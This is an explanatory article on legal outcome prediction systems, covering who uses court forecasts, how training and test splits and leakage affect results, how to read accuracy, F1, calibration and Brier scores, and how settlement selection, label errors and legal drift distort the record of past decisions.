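# Legal prediction systems: what outcome forecasts can and cannot show about judicial decisions

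## What legal prediction tools do and who uses them

Outcome prediction means estimating how a court will decide a case. Lawyers do it from experience. A legal prediction system finds patterns linking the features of past cases to their results, then applies them to a case whose result it has not been given. The output may be a single word, a probability or a sum of money. Researchers have built such systems for the United States Supreme Court, British employment tribunals and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a European state has violated someone's rights. Chinese courts have attracted the most work. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers, 78 of which used cases from Chinese courts. Tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending are different because they predict the defendant's behaviour rather than a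 court's decision. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) treats them separately.

### The questions at each stage of a dispute

Suppose a forklift's brakes fail and a warehouse worker is injured. The worker is thinking of suing the manufacturer in an American court. Before filing suit, the worker's lawyer wants to know whether the claim would succeed and how much it would bring in. At this point the lawyer has little to go on beyond the client's account, some medical bills and perhaps a maintenance log.

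If the worker sues, the lawyer files a complaint, the document that sets out the allegations, and the manufacturer files an answer. The manufacturer may also ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if every allegation is true. In 2021, McConnell and colleagues built a system that uses the text of complaints to predict whether motions in civil cases will succeed. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence, and either can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the undisputed facts settle the matter. A tool could also estimate that motion's chances.

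Parties can settle while a case is pending, and many do. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases (including dismissals on procedural grounds), won 22% and settled 34%. A pending lawsuit therefore has at least three possible outcomes, and a tool that predicts only "win" or "lose" leaves out settlement, which ended about a third of the sampled cases.

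The questions at trial are who will win and, if the worker does, how large the award will be. Researchers also study award amounts as a separate topic. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test, for predicting what the Strasbourg court awards for non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm such as distress that has no market price. Other models predict the length of criminal sentences, which would be the corresponding question if prosecutors had charged the manufacturer's managers with a crime.

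If the losing side appeals, the question becomes whether a higher court will overturn the result. Several judges usually sit on an appeal, so one can also try to predict how each will vote. In *Predicting Brazilian court decisions*, Lage-Freitas, Allende-Cid and colleagues (2019) worked with 4,043 cases from a Brazilian court. Their system predicted both the decision and whether the judges would be unanimous.

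### Users and their reasons

Everyone in the forklift dispute acts on a forecast. The worker must decide whether to file, and the manufacturer must decide whether to accept a settlement offer. The manufacturer's insurer must set a reserve, the sum it puts aside to pay the claim. A litigation funder, an investor who pays the costs of a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, must value the claim before committing money. People mostly make these forecasts informally, and the evidence Lera and colleagues collect suggests they don't make them very well. Litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases, and parties who reject a settlement offer frequently do worse at trial.

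Lawyers rarely tell a client only that they will win or lose. They add that the law might change, that the court might not accept the client's version of events, or that new issues might arise during the proceedings. For this reason, Medvedeva and McBride hesitate to call legal advice "prediction", though they accept the word in the sense that a lawyer, like a forecaster, is concerned with a result that does not yet exist.

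A forecast might be a partial substitute for legal advice for people who cannot easily pay for it. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) built a collection of cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims about matters such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. They argue that knowing the likely outcome improves access to justice and makes an amicable settlement easier to reach. In a conference talk, *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, Steffek (2026) names better contracts as another benefit. A party drafting a clause also has to anticipate how a court would treat it.

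A court with a long queue might want to use predictions to pick out the applications most likely to reveal a violation and hear them early. Some also hope that judges who can see a prediction will decide similar cases more consistently. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken (2021) think that predictors might reduce the rate of judicial error in the long run. But they argue that this would take major technical advances and a change of mind about whether a judge's main duty is to do justice in the individual case or to keep errors down across many cases. Medvedeva and McBride oppose any use of predictors by judges in reaching decisions, even to check a decision the judge already has in mind.

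Finally, researchers use forecasts to study the courts. If a model predicts one area of law well and another badly, that difference is itself a finding. Lera and colleagues are mainly interested in such differences, and care less about their overall score than about which disputes remain uncertain.

These users have different documents, so a system that works for one may be useless to another. Before applying to the Strasbourg court, an applicant has a personal account of the events and perhaps some domestic court decisions, normally in the language of that country. A large law firm has its own written submissions. The court has the arguments of both sides. Medvedeva and McBride found that most papers say their system could help "legal professionals" without specifying which ones or at what stage.

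### Kinds of tool

The simplest tools report statistics on past cases. A lawyer chooses a court, a type of claim and perhaps a judge, and the tool shows how many such cases settled, how long they took and how often a certain motion succeeded. The lawyer then makes their own forecast from these figures.

A trained predictor produces the forecast, and its inputs vary widely between systems. Solomonic, which makes a commercial forecaster, states in *Claim Forecast Analysis* that its model works from similar disputes and does not analyse the evidence, the legal arguments or the merits of the case. The system that Lera and colleagues built uses much more information, describing each document in a lawsuit by 98 features in three groups. The first group covers basic facts about the case: the area of law, the type of court, whether each party is a person, a company or a government body, and which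 motions the judge has already decided. The second group comes from the text of the filings. Software turns the filings into lists of 384 numbers, so that documents with similar stories or arguments get similar numbers, and then retrieves the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest resolved cases. The share of those cases that plaintiffs won becomes a feature of the new case. The third group records the experience and past win rates of the judge and the law firms.

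The model uses these features to calculate a probability for each of the three endings. It recalculates at every filing, so a case with ten documents yields ten successive forecasts. The win rates among similar earlier cases were the strongest predictors. An experienced litigator does something similar when a new case reminds them of old ones, but the litigator would also have some idea of why the old cases came out as they did.

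The newest approach uses a general large language model (LLM) instead of a purpose-built predictor. An LLM is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write. The user gives it the case and asks how the court will rule. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 30 Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. The model received the facts and the relevant national law, averaging about 5,000 words per case. It returned a reasoned assessment in titled paragraphs and a yes or no on whether the state had violated the right. One version of the instructions let the model choose its method, another listed the steps the court follows, and a third had the model work out those steps from the court's official guide.

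In practice, researchers combine these approaches. Lera and colleagues used a language model to extract information from each filing, then a conventional statistical method to make the forecasts.

The ambition to predict court decisions is much older than these tools. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described law itself as a prediction of what courts will do. Sixty years later the political scientist Fred Kort tried to make such predictions with a formula. Kort (1957), in *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, used some of the Supreme Court's decisions on the right to a lawyer to derive a numerical value for each factual element that seemed relevant, then used those values to predict the remaining decisions. Kort (1958), in *Reply to Fisher's Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions*, told a critic that the formula was only a method of approximation.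 Others tallied the justices' votes, which a law review article of the time, *The Supreme Court – October 1957 Term*, dismissed as a "numbers game". A symposium issue titled *Jurimetrics* (1963) included a study by Glendon Schubert of the justices' attitudes and votes in the 1961 Term, and Nagel (1965), in *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, compared three statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. Mackaay and Robillard were already using machine learning in 1974, according to McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, and neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights, were applied to construction disputes in the 1990s. De Mulder and Combrink-Kuiters (1996) described a project that drew its facts from the texts of earlier verdicts as extremely time-consuming, because researchers had to select the cases and list the possible factors before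 they could calculate anything. Online publication of judgments and better machine learning have since removed much of that work. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, designed a model to cover the court's whole history instead of a single term, and research on other courts has grown quickly since about 2015.

### Training sets and test sets

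Every modern experiment still follows Kort's procedure of deriving values from some decisions and trying them on the rest. The model learns from a training set of decided cases, each with a label such as "violation" or "no violation". The learning procedure adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels reasonably well. Researchers then give the model a test set of other decided cases without their labels, and count how many of its answers are right. They keep the two sets separate because a flexible model can come close to memorising its training cases, and a good score on those would be little evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

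Many researchers set aside a random selection of cases for testing. A temporal split, in which every test case is later than every training case, is closer to real use. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained models on 1,806 Strasbourg cases decided up to 2018 and tested them on 540 cases decided in 2019, then repeated the exercise with other years. Lera and colleagues ordered their lawsuits by starting date, trained on the earliest 82,176 and tested on the latest 20,545. They also kept all the documents from a lawsuit in the same set, since a model trained on the complaint would have an unfair advantage when tested on the defendant's answer. Their model predicted the correct outcome for 61% of test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement.

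The division between training and test cases is harder to enforce with a general language model, because the company that built it chose the training texts, which may include published judgments. Raina and colleagues used only cases published from April 2025 onwards, to reduce the chance that GPT-5.4 had been trained on them.

### Identification, categorisation and forecasting

The documents in a test set can reveal the outcomes a model is supposed to predict, even if none of them were used in training. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) therefore splits what researchers call "prediction" into three tasks.

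Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. For example, a tool might receive the full text of a Strasbourg judgment, including the line in which the court holds that there has been a violation. A keyword search is often enough. The task is still useful because training data must be labelled, and the official codes that record how American lawsuits ended are frequently wrong.

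Outcome categorisation means sorting decided cases by result, using the published judgment with the verdict removed. Xie and colleagues give their models the judge's summary of the facts and claims in an employment case, and the models label the case as a win, loss or partial win for the claimant, or as "other". The same judge decided the case, so the choice of what to include in the summary may already lean towards the result.

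Outcome forecasting uses only material available before the decision was made. When the Strasbourg court wants a government to respond to an application, it publishes a "communicated case", which summarises the applicant's account and contains questions for the government. In a Hungarian case communicated in June 2014, for instance, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. Judgment often follows years later, so these documents can be used to forecast outcomes that are not yet known. But Medvedeva and colleagues report that the court communicates only some 15–20% of applications. Someone still deciding whether to apply also has no such document to enter into a tool.

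Published work does not always use these terms consistently. Raina and colleagues call their task "legal case forecasting", but their model received the facts as the court had written them in its judgment, so the task is categorisation in the terms used here. The same is true of most of the literature. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers in their survey used data suitable for predicting a decision. They argue that a forecasting system may still learn from finished judgments, provided that its test uses only information that existed before the court decided.

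## How to read an accuracy figure

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is usually the first number a paper reports. Its meaning depends on how often the court reaches each outcome. If an appeal court decided 100 appeals last year, reversing the lower court in 73 and affirming in 27, the base rate of reversal, or how often that outcome occurs in the cases considered, is 73%. Someone who predicted reversal in every case without reading any of them would be 73% accurate.

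The majority baseline is the accuracy achieved by always predicting the most common outcome. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) tested a forecasting model on 56 cases from one term of the US Supreme Court, which had reversed in 41 of them. Always predicting reversal would have been right in 73% of those cases, so a model's accuracy for such a court doesn't mean much unless it is higher than that.

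The baseline can also change over time. Plaintiffs most often lost in the whole sample of lawsuits that Lera and colleagues collected, but settlement was the most common outcome in the later documents on which they tested their model. Some of that shift may come from counting documents instead of cases, but a lawyer at the time could not have known that "settlement" would become the best blind guess. A simple model is often a harder baseline to beat. One that Lera and colleagues built from just the basic facts of each case was right 58% of the time, only three percentage points less than their full model.

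### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a predictor for the invented court gets 60 of the 73 reversals and 15 of the 27 affirmances right. Its accuracy is 75%, two percentage points better than guessing reversal every time.

| | Court reversed | Court affirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted "reversed" | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Predicted "affirmed" | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Precision is the share of predictions of a given outcome that are correct, calculated along a row. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the predictor identified correctly, calculated down a column. For reversals, precision is 60/72, or 0.83, and recall is 60/73, or 0.82. For affirmances, precision is 15/28, or 0.54, and recall is 15/27, or 0.56.

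The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a predictor needs both to be high to get a high F1. Here F1 is 0.83 for reversals and 0.55 for affirmances. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores with equal weight, however rare one outcome is, and comes to 0.69.

The blind guess does much worse on this measure. For reversals it has a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.84. It never predicts an affirmance, so its F1 for affirmances is 0, and its macro-F1 is 0.42. Some papers report a weighted average, which counts each outcome in proportion to its frequency. The blind guess then scores 0.62, so it matters which average a paper used.

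Whether the predictor is much better than the blind guess depends on what someone needs it for. It gets 15 more affirmances right and 13 more reversals wrong, a net gain of only two for anyone who just wants as many right answers as possible. But a party defending the lower court's ruling wants to know whether its case is one of the 27 affirmances, and the blind guess is useless for that.

Real systems can be very uneven in this respect. When Lera and colleagues' model predicted a win for the plaintiff, it was right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. It predicted settlement much more freely. It identified 84% of the documents from settled cases, but only 57% of its settlement predictions were correct. A plaintiff's lawyer could give some weight to a predicted win, but little to the absence of one.

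### Probabilities and the price of a settlement

A yes-or-no forecast leaves out the probability of winning. Suppose the injured warehouse worker would receive $400,000 by winning at trial, continuing through trial would cost the worker another $50,000, and the manufacturer offers $200,000 to settle. With a 75% chance of winning, continuing is worth 0.75 × $400,000 − $50,000, or $250,000 on average, so the worker should refuse the offer (leaving aside any dislike of risk). With a 55% chance, continuing is worth $170,000, so the worker should accept. The yes-or-no forecast is "win" in both cases.

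The probability also has to be right. If a tool gives 75% to claims that in fact succeed 55% of the time, it will lead the worker to turn down $200,000 for something worth $170,000. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. To check it, researchers sort the forecasts into bands and compare each band with the results. The invented predictor might look like this:

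| Stated chance of reversal | Appeals | Court reversed | Share reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 32 | 24 | 75% | 5 points |
| 45% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 10 points |
| 15% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of cases. Here it is 6.4 points, or 0.064. The result depends partly on how many bands the researcher chooses. Stiglitz used ten for individual votes but three for the 56 cases, because ten bands would have averaged fewer than six cases each.

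The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of reversal and the result, counting a reversal as 1 and an affirmance as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, if the court reverses, and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it affirms, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The invented predictor's Brier score is 0.165.

A Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline. A forecaster who gives 50% every time scores 0.25, the figure that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a test of language models on real-world events, uses for guessing. One who knows the base rate and gives 73% every time scores 0.197, and one who is certain of reversal every time scores 0.27. The choice of baseline can make a model look better than it is. Stiglitz compares the model's votes with a forecaster who is certain of reversal, whose Brier score is 0.35. A forecaster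 who gave every vote the base rate of 65% would have scored about 0.23, which is harder to beat.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a standard method to split the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty depends only on how balanced the outcomes are, and is 0.197 for the invented court. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate groups of cases with different outcome rates, and lowers the predictor's score by 0.037. Reliability measures the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and adds 0.005, giving a total of 0.165.

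The split shows why good calibration alone is not enough. The forecaster who gives 73% every time has a calibration error of zero but no resolution, and would give every client the same advice. The split also shows why Brier scores from different courts are hard to compare. Where judges reverse 90% of the time, a forecaster who knows only the base rate already scores 0.09.

A lawyer pricing a settlement needs both calibration and resolution, and may get them only in some cases. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty. When the probability was in the middle of the range, the predicted outcome was right about half the time.

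### Which cases are in the test

Suppose a new judge joins the invented court in January and the court starts to reverse more employment rulings. A random split puts some of that year's employment appeals in the training set and others in the test set. The model learns the change from the training cases, which raises its accuracy on the test cases. A lawyer forecasting in January would have none of those decisions to learn from.

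Stiglitz's reason for training only on terms before the test term is that cases from the same term share conditions, such as the public mood and relations among the justices, and a random split passes information about those conditions to the model. Many researchers use cross-validation, which repeats a random split several times with a different portion of the cases held back each time. This makes the score steadier, but the information still reaches the model. Stiglitz notes that one earlier Supreme Court model scored 74% with random splits and another scored 70% with a temporal split, so the test design may explain part of the gap. A temporal split can also mislead, because the test year may be unusual. Repeating the test on several years helps to reveal this.

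Accuracy also depends on the mix of outcomes in the test set. A model trained on lopsided data may learn little more than to predict the common outcome, so researchers often discard cases with that outcome until the two are equal. This is reasonable for training, but balancing the test set changes the meaning of the score. If the invented court's test set contained all 27 affirmances and a random 27 of the reversals, the same predictor would score about 69% instead of 75%, but it would be 19 points above the baseline instead of two.

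The precision figures change more. About 76% of the predictor's "affirmed" answers would be correct on the balanced set, but only 54% are correct in the real court. A lawyer who relied on the published figure would be far too confident that a ruling would survive.

The same thing happens when a tool moves to a place with a different base rate. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023, an earlier version of their 2024 paper) gives the example of a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from across the United States. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data, so a warning of violence there would be right much less often.

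### How much could be luck

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of cases. The usual measure of its sampling error is the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the share correct and n is the number of cases. For 80% correct on 60 cases, that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60, or about 5.2 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on each side of the score, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy between about 70% and 90%. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many cases.

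The invented predictor's 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which easily includes the baseline of 73%. A better way to compare two predictors on the same cases is to look only at the cases on which they disagree. Here, those are the 28 appeals the predictor marked "affirmed", of which it got 15 right and the blind guess got 13. A fair coin would get at least 15 of the 28 right more than 40% of the time. Yet the predictor can clearly tell cases apart, since the court affirmed 54% of the appeals the predictor marked "affirmed" and only 17% of the rest.

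The formula assumes that each prediction is a separate piece of evidence. Nine votes in one Supreme Court case are not independent, because the justices are considering the same dispute, and the same is true of ten documents from one lawsuit. A paper may therefore report thousands of predictions but have far fewer independent tests. Small subgroups provide even less evidence. Stiglitz's model was right in every due process case, but there were only three. The range also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so a change in the court next year could move the score outside it.

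### Comparisons with human experts

Claims that a model has beaten lawyers need the same care, beginning with what each side knew and when. Stiglitz's model had to make its final prediction as oral argument ended, using only the case documents and the argument. Stiglitz compared it with users of a prediction website, who could read commentary, follow the political news and wait until just before the decision. Stiglitz acknowledges that this favoured the humans. The model was still six percentage points more accurate on case outcomes, a lead of three or four cases out of 56.

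It also matters whether the humans answered alone. Stiglitz describes an earlier contest, on the court's 2002 term, in which experts made their predictions before oral argument with roughly the same information as the model. Their individual predictions were right 59% of the time. Letting the experts on each case vote raised the figure to 66% without giving them any new information. Comparing one lawyer with a model that averages many runs would therefore give the model an advantage that comes mostly from averaging, not from a better grasp of law.

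De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, trained three models on 612,961 Brazilian small-claims appeals and compared them with 22 experts. On the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses unrelated to the results, the best model scored 0.37 and the experts 0.13. The invented predictor would also score 0.37, so a model can clearly beat specialists on this measure and still make many mistakes. The experts scored so low that the task may not have closely resembled their normal work. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of appeals has also learned the base rate, so a fair comparison would give the experts that number too.

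### Questions to ask of a published figure

Kapoor and colleagues argue that nobody can say what an AI system is good for without first asking how its makers evaluated it. For a court predictor, that means asking:

- What did it predict, and did every document it used exist before the decision?
- What would the majority baseline, or a very simple model, have scored on the same cases?
- How well did it do on the rarer outcome?
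- Did the test cases come after the training cases, and did they keep their natural mix of outcomes?
- How many separate cases were there, and how wide is the 95% range?
- If it gives probabilities, how often did its 70% forecasts come true?
- If humans took part, what did they know, when did they answer, and did they answer alone?
- Do the test cases resemble the one the user has in hand?

A very high score is a good reason to check for leakage, which is information in the input that exists only because the case has already been decided. Leakage can raise a score a great deal. Medvedeva and McBride found accuracies between 56% and 79% in the few papers with suitable data, while many other papers report more than 90%. They consider tests on pending cases the most dependable, because researchers collect the documents before the court rules. Stiglitz has started posting such predictions for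 the Supreme Court's 2025 term.

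## What past decisions contain, what they leave out and how they age

A prediction system can learn only from disputes that produced a decision. Most disputes never produce one, and those that do are not a random sample. Researchers call the resulting distortion a selection effect. It affects the test cases as much as the training cases, so a good test score does not rule it out. Past decisions also become less useful for prediction as the law, the courts and the disputes that reach them change.

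### From a grievance to a row of data

Most people with a grievance never sue. Surveys cited in Siegelman and Donohue's *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) suggest that people who say they have experienced employment discrimination are less likely to complain, see a lawyer or file a lawsuit than people with almost any other kind of dispute. Grievances that never become lawsuits leave no court file for a model to learn from.

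Settlement removes another group of disputes from the record of decisions, because a settled lawsuit may leave a file but no judge has ruled on who should have won. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) put the settlement rate in the United States at around two-thirds and report that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. The figure depends on the courts sampled and what counts as a settlement, and Lera and colleagues found only 34%.

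Courts also refuse to hear cases. An application to the European Court of Human Rights must first pass an admissibility stage, where the court rejects many complaints that would have ended in "no violation". Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 1,230 cases with a violation of the right to an effective remedy and 170 without one. That 88% violation rate greatly overstates a new applicant's chance of success because it leaves out everyone the court turned away. The US Supreme Court picks its own cases and, according to the common view that Stiglitz describes, prefers those it wants to reverse.

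Even when a judge decides a case, the decision may never be published. Siegelman and Donohue searched LEXIS, a commercial database of court decisions, for the 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal court in Chicago from mid-1972 to the end of 1986. Only 867 (20%) had produced a published opinion. In samples from other cities, the share ranged from 30% in New York to under 6% in Atlanta and New Orleans, so a collection of published opinions overrepresents some courts and underrepresents others.

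They then read the court files for a sample of about a hundred Chicago cases of each kind.

| | No published opinion | Published opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 1% | 8% |
| Class action | 2% | 13% |
| Claim of age discrimination | 7% | 25% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $12,375 | $47,907 |

The award figures come from fewer than twenty cases in each group, and the difference in plaintiffs' wins could be chance. A case can settle and still have a published opinion, because the judge may have published a ruling on an earlier motion. But the published cases were clearly more complex and less likely to settle, so a model trained on them would learn about an unusual kind of lawsuit.

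Finally, someone has to label each judgment, and judgments don't always fit the labels available. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling sorted cases into "violation" and "no violation", and left out 90 of the 630 right-to-life cases they found because those contained both findings. Siegelman and Donohue counted lawsuits that the plaintiff dropped as wins for the defendant. These make up 11 of the 29 defence wins in their unpublished sample, so treating them as a separate outcome would change the win rate.

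### Why close disputes go to trial

Settlement has attracted more theory than any of the other filters, because whether the parties settle depends on how they expect the case to end. The best-known account, Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), represents every dispute as a point on a line. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the dispute lies. The legal standard is also a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case to the right of it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their dispute lies, and each uses that estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win.

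The two sides go to trial if the plaintiff's probability exceeds the defendant's by more than (C − S)/J, where C is their combined cost of going to trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. Suppose the injured warehouse worker and the forklift manufacturer are arguing over $400,000, a trial would cost each of them $50,000, and settling would cost nothing. They go to trial if the worker's probability is more than 25 percentage points higher than the manufacturer's.

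Suppose the worker's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard and the manufacturer's falls one standard deviation (a typical error) to the left. The worker expects a 50% chance of winning, while the manufacturer puts the worker's chance at 16%. The worker won't take less than $150,000 and the manufacturer won't pay more than about $114,000, so they go to trial. If both estimates were three standard deviations further to the right, the two sides would disagree about the facts as much as before, but the worker would put the chance at 99.9% and the manufacturer at about 98%. Any payment between roughly $350,000 and $441,000 would then be better for both than a trial.

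Clear cases therefore settle, and close ones are more likely to go to trial. As the parties estimate their positions more accurately, a dispute must be closer to the standard to reach trial. As their estimates approach perfect accuracy, the tried cases split evenly around the standard and plaintiffs win 50% of them, regardless of what the law is or how the full set of disputes is distributed.

Suppose 1,000 workers each have a dispute with a manufacturer. In 800 of the disputes the outcome is clear and the parties settle. The other 200 are close and go to trial, where the workers win 100, or 50%. The trial record would be the same whether 700 of the 800 settled claims were strong or only 100 were. But if all 1,000 disputes had gone to trial, the workers would have won 800 in the first case and 200 in the second.

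A model trained on the 200 trials can also misjudge how much a piece of evidence matters. If a missing maintenance log nearly always made the manufacturer lose, most disputes with a missing log would settle. The few that went to trial would be those in which something else helped the manufacturer, such as a worker having ignored a warning light. In the trial record, workers whose cases involved a missing log might then win no more often than other workers. The model would give the log no weight, and it would be wrong about most of the workers who asked for a forecast.

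Selection also affects what an accuracy score means. If the cases that go to trial are mostly close, a model that gets 70% of them right has been tested on the disputes that are hardest to predict. Ordinary disputes may be much easier to predict than that score suggests, but a test on tried cases can't establish that.

### Conditions and criticisms

The 50% prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. An employer that loses a discrimination case may face further claims and a damaged reputation, so it has reason to settle the cases it would probably lose. Siegelman and Donohue put plaintiffs' win rate at trial in such cases at perhaps as low as 20%, which the model can explain by the employer's higher stakes. The model also assumes that the parties settle whenever a deal would benefit both, though real negotiations can fail even then.

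Priest and Klein relied on diagrams and informal argument. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the win rate converges on 50% under the model's assumptions. But selection doesn't always bring the rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. Whether it does depends on the mix of disputes and on how well the parties predict outcomes.

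A more serious objection is that one side often knows more than the other. A surgeon may know that an operation went wrong when the patient can only suspect it. Surgeons who know they are at fault will accept a settlement offer that other surgeons refuse, so the cases that go to trial are mainly those the patient will lose. Klerman and Lee cite a 1996 proof by Steven Shavell that, in models of this kind, "any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible".

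Priest and Klein also believed that American litigation was close to the limit in which their prediction holds. Only about 1% of lawsuits went to trial, and they assumed that the rest settled, but judges dispose of many lawsuits on motions. The settlement rate is nearer two-thirds, which implies that the parties' forecasts are much less accurate than Priest and Klein thought and that selection is only partial. For that reason, Klerman and Lee's *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) argues that win rates still respond to changes in the law, though selection weakens the response.

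The broader claim that tried cases are not a random sample has held up better than the 50% figure. Nearly all studies find a win rate other than 50%. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found rates very close to 50% where about one case in ten went to trial and rates far from 50% where trials were common, which fits the model. The most direct evidence of selection comes from Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice, which Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test. Experts read the files of both settled and tried claims and judged whether there had been a medical error. Of the claims with an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one.

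Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found contrary evidence when they compared settlements with court awards in New York. The averages were very close and the distributions remarkably similar, so selection there may have been weak or absent. However, they also show that modified versions of the standard models fit the data.

Developers could at least guess how their training data were skewed if the missing cases were simply the clear ones on both sides. The malpractice result makes this harder, because the missing cases there are disproportionately the good claims, and in another area of law they might be the bad ones.

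### Stiglitz's test with predicted probabilities

Observed win rates are a poor test of Priest and Klein's theory for another reason. If plaintiffs win half of their trials, every case may have been a toss-up, or half may have been hopeless and half certain to succeed. Stiglitz therefore tested the theory with the probabilities that the Supreme Court forecasting model gave before the decisions. If parties mostly litigate close cases, the probabilities should cluster around 50%. If they litigate cases that one side is sure to lose, many should lie near 0% or 100%.

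For the 56 cases in the test term, the average predicted chance of reversal was 65%. Most forecasts were at or somewhat above 50%, and very few showed either party as almost certain to lose. Stiglitz attributes the higher chance of reversal to the court's choice of cases and concludes that the results largely support the theory. The average was lowest in criminal procedure, at 54%, perhaps because a defendant facing prison will pursue a weaker argument than a company with money at stake.

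The theory predicts this pattern, but it has other possible causes. A model that picks up little useful information about a case will give it a middling probability, even if a specialist would find the outcome obvious, and such a model can still be well calibrated. The forecasts also draw on the oral argument, which the parties hadn't heard when they decided whether to settle or appeal. There is also no comparison group of disputes that ended earlier. Stiglitz suggests creating one by training a model only on information available for all appeals, then comparing the cases that reached the Supreme Court with those that stopped one level below.

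### What a label records

During training, each label counts as the correct answer. But the label records what a court did, and courts make mistakes. Siegelman and Donohue illustrate the unorthodox decisions that appeal courts soon reverse with a federal trial judge's ruling that secular humanism is a religion and that public schools could not present it. In a dataset of trial rulings, the ruling would count as a win for the plaintiffs unless someone had linked it to the appeal.

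Many mistakes never reach an appeal court. In the Chicago samples, a party appealed in 20% of the cases with a published opinion and in only 2% of those without one. An error in a case without a published opinion would probably stay in the record unmarked.

Isolated errors mostly add noise, but a model can learn a consistent error. Suppose an employment tribunal tends to disbelieve part-time workers. Of 100 claims they bring, 60 should succeed, but the tribunal allows only 40 of these and rejects everything else. Measured against the tribunal's decisions, a model that copied it perfectly would score 100%, while one that applied the law perfectly would score 80%, and further training would teach the second model to reject the other 20 valid claims. The first model is more useful to a client who wants to know what this tribunal will do, but not to someone who wants to know whether the claim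 is valid. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these purposes.

Exposing the problem requires someone outside the court to assess the claims, as the medical experts did with the malpractice files. More data from the same tribunal wouldn't expose it.

### When the law changes

A label that was right when the court gave it can become wrong later. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, black workers challenged a power company that required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. The court of appeals upheld the requirements because it found no intent to discriminate. In 1971 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that requirements that appear neutral but disqualify a disproportionate number of black applicants can be discriminatory unless the employer shows that they relate to the job. The right forecast on the same facts then changed from a win for the company to a win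 for the workers. A model trained on earlier decisions that depended on intent would have kept predicting a win for the company. Siegelman and Donohue point out that if the plaintiff had settled, the Supreme Court might never have faced such a case.

Drift is change over time in law, courts or cases that makes old patterns less reliable. It can happen without a new legal rule. Siegelman and Donohue found that the number of employment discrimination lawsuits, the share that settle and the share that plaintiffs win all vary with the unemployment rate. The published record can also change. LEXIS carried opinions from 6% of the Chicago cases filed in 1974 and 27% of those filed in 1986. The mix of cases that reach a decision will change again if parties begin to settle because of forecasts.

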